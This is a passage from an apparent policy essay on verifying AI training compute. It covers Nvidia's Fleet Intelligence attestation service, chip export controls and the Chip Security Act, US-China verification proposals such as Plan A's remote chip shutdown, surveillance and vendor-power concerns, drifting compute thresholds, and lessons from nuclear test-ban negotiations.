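The service uses a program called an agent on each server. Every day or on demand, the agent requests an attestation from the GPU covering its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service marks it as a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, so a Hopper chip such as the H100 can be enrolled in the service without attestation.

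The agent also collects readings, which Nvidia (2026) lists as including power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and network use.

Fleet Intelligence does not report on training runs. A chip with genuine firmware passes the firmware check whether it is training a model, running one for customers or idle. The readings are more promising because they resemble those Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, and the time a chip spends working gives an upper limit on its computation. But Nvidia describes only the firmware evidence as signed by the chip. The readings pass through software on a server the operator controls, so a dishonest operator might be able to change them.

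Nvidia's announcement also gave no details of how the tool verifies location. Its product description mentions only "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer enrols under one site. A smuggler could leave chips unenrolled, so the requirement will work only if someone investigates chips missing from the service. Nvidia says it will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

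Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using the chip. A customer in a restricted country can rent accelerators over the internet from a data centre that lawfully owns them. The Commerce Department issued rules against this in November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia says it is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide.

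Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls, and the Chip Security Act would require it. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would also make chip manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

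The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

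The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic site audits would qualify. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" visits need not be random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The text also limits the department to techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law, so the act is unlikely to lead to a new kind of meter.

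Mondaq reports that the Senate added the bill to its annual defence authorisation bill, along with two others on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills on 3 December 2026. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed to stay in the final version, according to the same sources. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for half a century.

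An exporting state can tolerate losing some chips. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence disappeared and ended up in one data centre. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, those 1,000 chips would take 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. This would hardly change the balance of computing power between two countries. But under a treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, whoever held those chips could break the agreement in 29 days.

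### Rival states

The United States and China have no agreement to verify each other's AI training. After a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. As far as published reports show, the talks have not produced any limit on training or any means of checking one.

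Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to use it to give AI control time to catch up with AI's abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that both would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safeguards, and noted that China already requires companies to register and test models. Sharing test methods would be easier to start with than verifying training, because neither side would have to admit inspectors.

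Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to regulate AI together, goes much further. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises its rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they ran the code they claimed. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either country halt the chips at any time.

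A public list of run sizes would reveal more than the yes-or-no report described earlier, but an enclave could still supply the proof about the code. Keep the Future Human proposes something closer to a compute meter. Hardware would first report how much computation it performs to a custodian in its own country. Later, it would also report directly to an international agency, so that the custodian could not change the figure.

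AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states do not need to wait for special hardware. Inspectors could work beside a company's staff, question them, examine the machines and see its data, which would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. But rival states would be reluctant to give each other's inspectors this much access.

### Surveillance and remote shutdown

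Several critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that American law already controls addictive medicines in a similar way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and records of sales, and that most people hardly notice. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not reach ordinary computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of such devices seemed likely to roughly double from today's level, Plan A would consider limiting it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

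This reply is convincing about private individuals but less so about states. The comparison with medicines covers registration and inspection, but no foreign government can disable a pharmacy's stock. A halt under Plan A would stop whatever the chips were doing, including work for hospitals or banks. Each country could retaliate in kind, which might deter misuse, but the country that relied more on AI would have more to lose.

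A monitor that only signs reports can't stop a chip, so governments could accept the reports without accepting an off-switch. They would then lose the main benefit of chips that must report to keep working, and would have to search for undeclared computation by other means.

Fleet Intelligence raises the same worry on a smaller scale. In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as optional, but it will become mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia also said at the time that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It says the service's agent can only read data, not change the server's settings, and has published the agent's source code. Customers can check that code rather than rely on Nvidia's word, but it does not include the chip's firmware.

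### Power in one vendor or state

Nvidia designs the chips, certifies their keys, runs the service that verifies their attestations, and has now decided which companies must use it. Those companies will regularly send Nvidia, their main supplier, data on how heavily they use its products. Infobae, citing Reuters, also reports a concern about control within Nvidia, because the heads of compliance, security and intelligence will all report to the chief executive. Because Nvidia is American, the US government may also gain influence over foreign data centres through it. China raised a similar fear when it accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20 chip.

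Fist and colleagues recommend only measures that avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They still include verification technology, because it could allow agreements between parties that do not trust each other.

Governments can misuse their discretion too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on how risky each company seems are "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence", because judging risk is subjective. A rule that sets a fixed share of compute leaves officials less room to favour one company, although someone still has to decide which work counts towards that share.

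Using several certifiers for each chip, or sending reports to several governments, would spread the power more widely. Neither would make the vendor's hardware trustworthy, and a buyer who distrusts Nvidia has few other suppliers of comparable chips.

### Thresholds that go out of date

As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Better algorithms also let models trained below the threshold do things that once required training above it. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run by computing for longer when they answer. Regulators will want to raise the threshold if they have too many models to examine, or lower it if they fear capable small models.

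Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He regards the threshold as a warning indicator and thinks the parties will have to revise it.

A monitoring program can easily lower its compute threshold, but a lower threshold is harder to enforce. Suppose better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a given model each year. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same models. At a site with 10,000 accelerators and an inspection every 90 days, the share of capacity that could safely go unexplained would drop from 13% to 1.6%.

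Dean and Larsen's approach limits the share of compute, so no one has to guess how much compute a dangerous model needs. But better algorithms would still let a company achieve more with the same 20% share.

### The lesson of the test-ban talks

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they also offered a chance to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including inspection procedures, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks.

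Daley fears that AI monitoring could get caught in a loop. A state worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which makes its compliance harder to confirm. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more worried about spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because the tools that find a hidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. For example, a series of simple attestations might show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored records years later, with better AI.

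The daily yes-or-no answers about the hypothetical run, which would give away its training speed, lend this argument some support.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Enclaves and range proofs are attempts at this. He says it remains conjecture whether any system can achieve it against a state, and that some leakage is unavoidable.

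Daley also proposes joint testing before governments settle on their positions. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, and AI would need much shorter rounds. The first agreement might require only advance notice of large runs, not a limit on them. Each side would commit to less, but Daley expects this to appeal only if neither side thinks a small lead could become permanent.

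The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, in which countries compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and argues that methods for counting and capping weapons do not fit. That is a good objection to a treaty that claims to limit AI as a whole, but it has less force against a narrow agreement on large training runs, because governments can count chips without having to measure intelligence.

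The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty suggests that governments may first agree on rules they can verify with little intrusion. For AI, these might cover the location of chips and the construction of large data centres. Rules on the computation in each training run might come later.

### What commercial customers will pay for

Gloria Z argued that companies selling private AI services would solve many monitoring problems at their own expense. They have already paid for measures such as protected accelerators, encrypted links, remote attestation and outside audits of the software. Customers who send confidential documents to an AI service have a direct interest in all of these.

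Operators had reasons to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence that had little to do with private AI. The service is free, and Nvidia promotes it mainly as a way to find faults, reduce downtime and get a better return on expensive chips. It reached more than 100,000 GPUs before Nvidia announced any requirement to use it.

Commercial customers have little reason to pay for the other features that monitoring needs. A bank that rents ten protected servers wants to know that nobody can read its data, and doesn't care whether the operator is secretly training a model on 10,000 other servers. It doesn't need a signed FLOP count, and its data is safer with the performance counters off. Most customers also trust the data centre's operator not to attach probes to the memory, so chip makers can sell enclaves that a hostile owner could defeat. Customers wouldn't pay for jointly built machines to total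 the FLOP counts, or for certificates signed by rival governments.

Export controls could give companies a reason to adopt some of the missing monitoring, because access to chips is valuable. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules would slow business with honest buyers. Registers and location checks could spread this way, but exporters do not need to know the size of a training run.

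Governments themselves would therefore probably have to fund the FLOP meter and the defences against hostile owners. Britain's research agency has already paid for design work on FlexHEG, and Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up verification technology. Petrie and Aarne expect the new chips to take years to develop, and if governments waited for a treaty before ordering them, that work would start only after the treaty.
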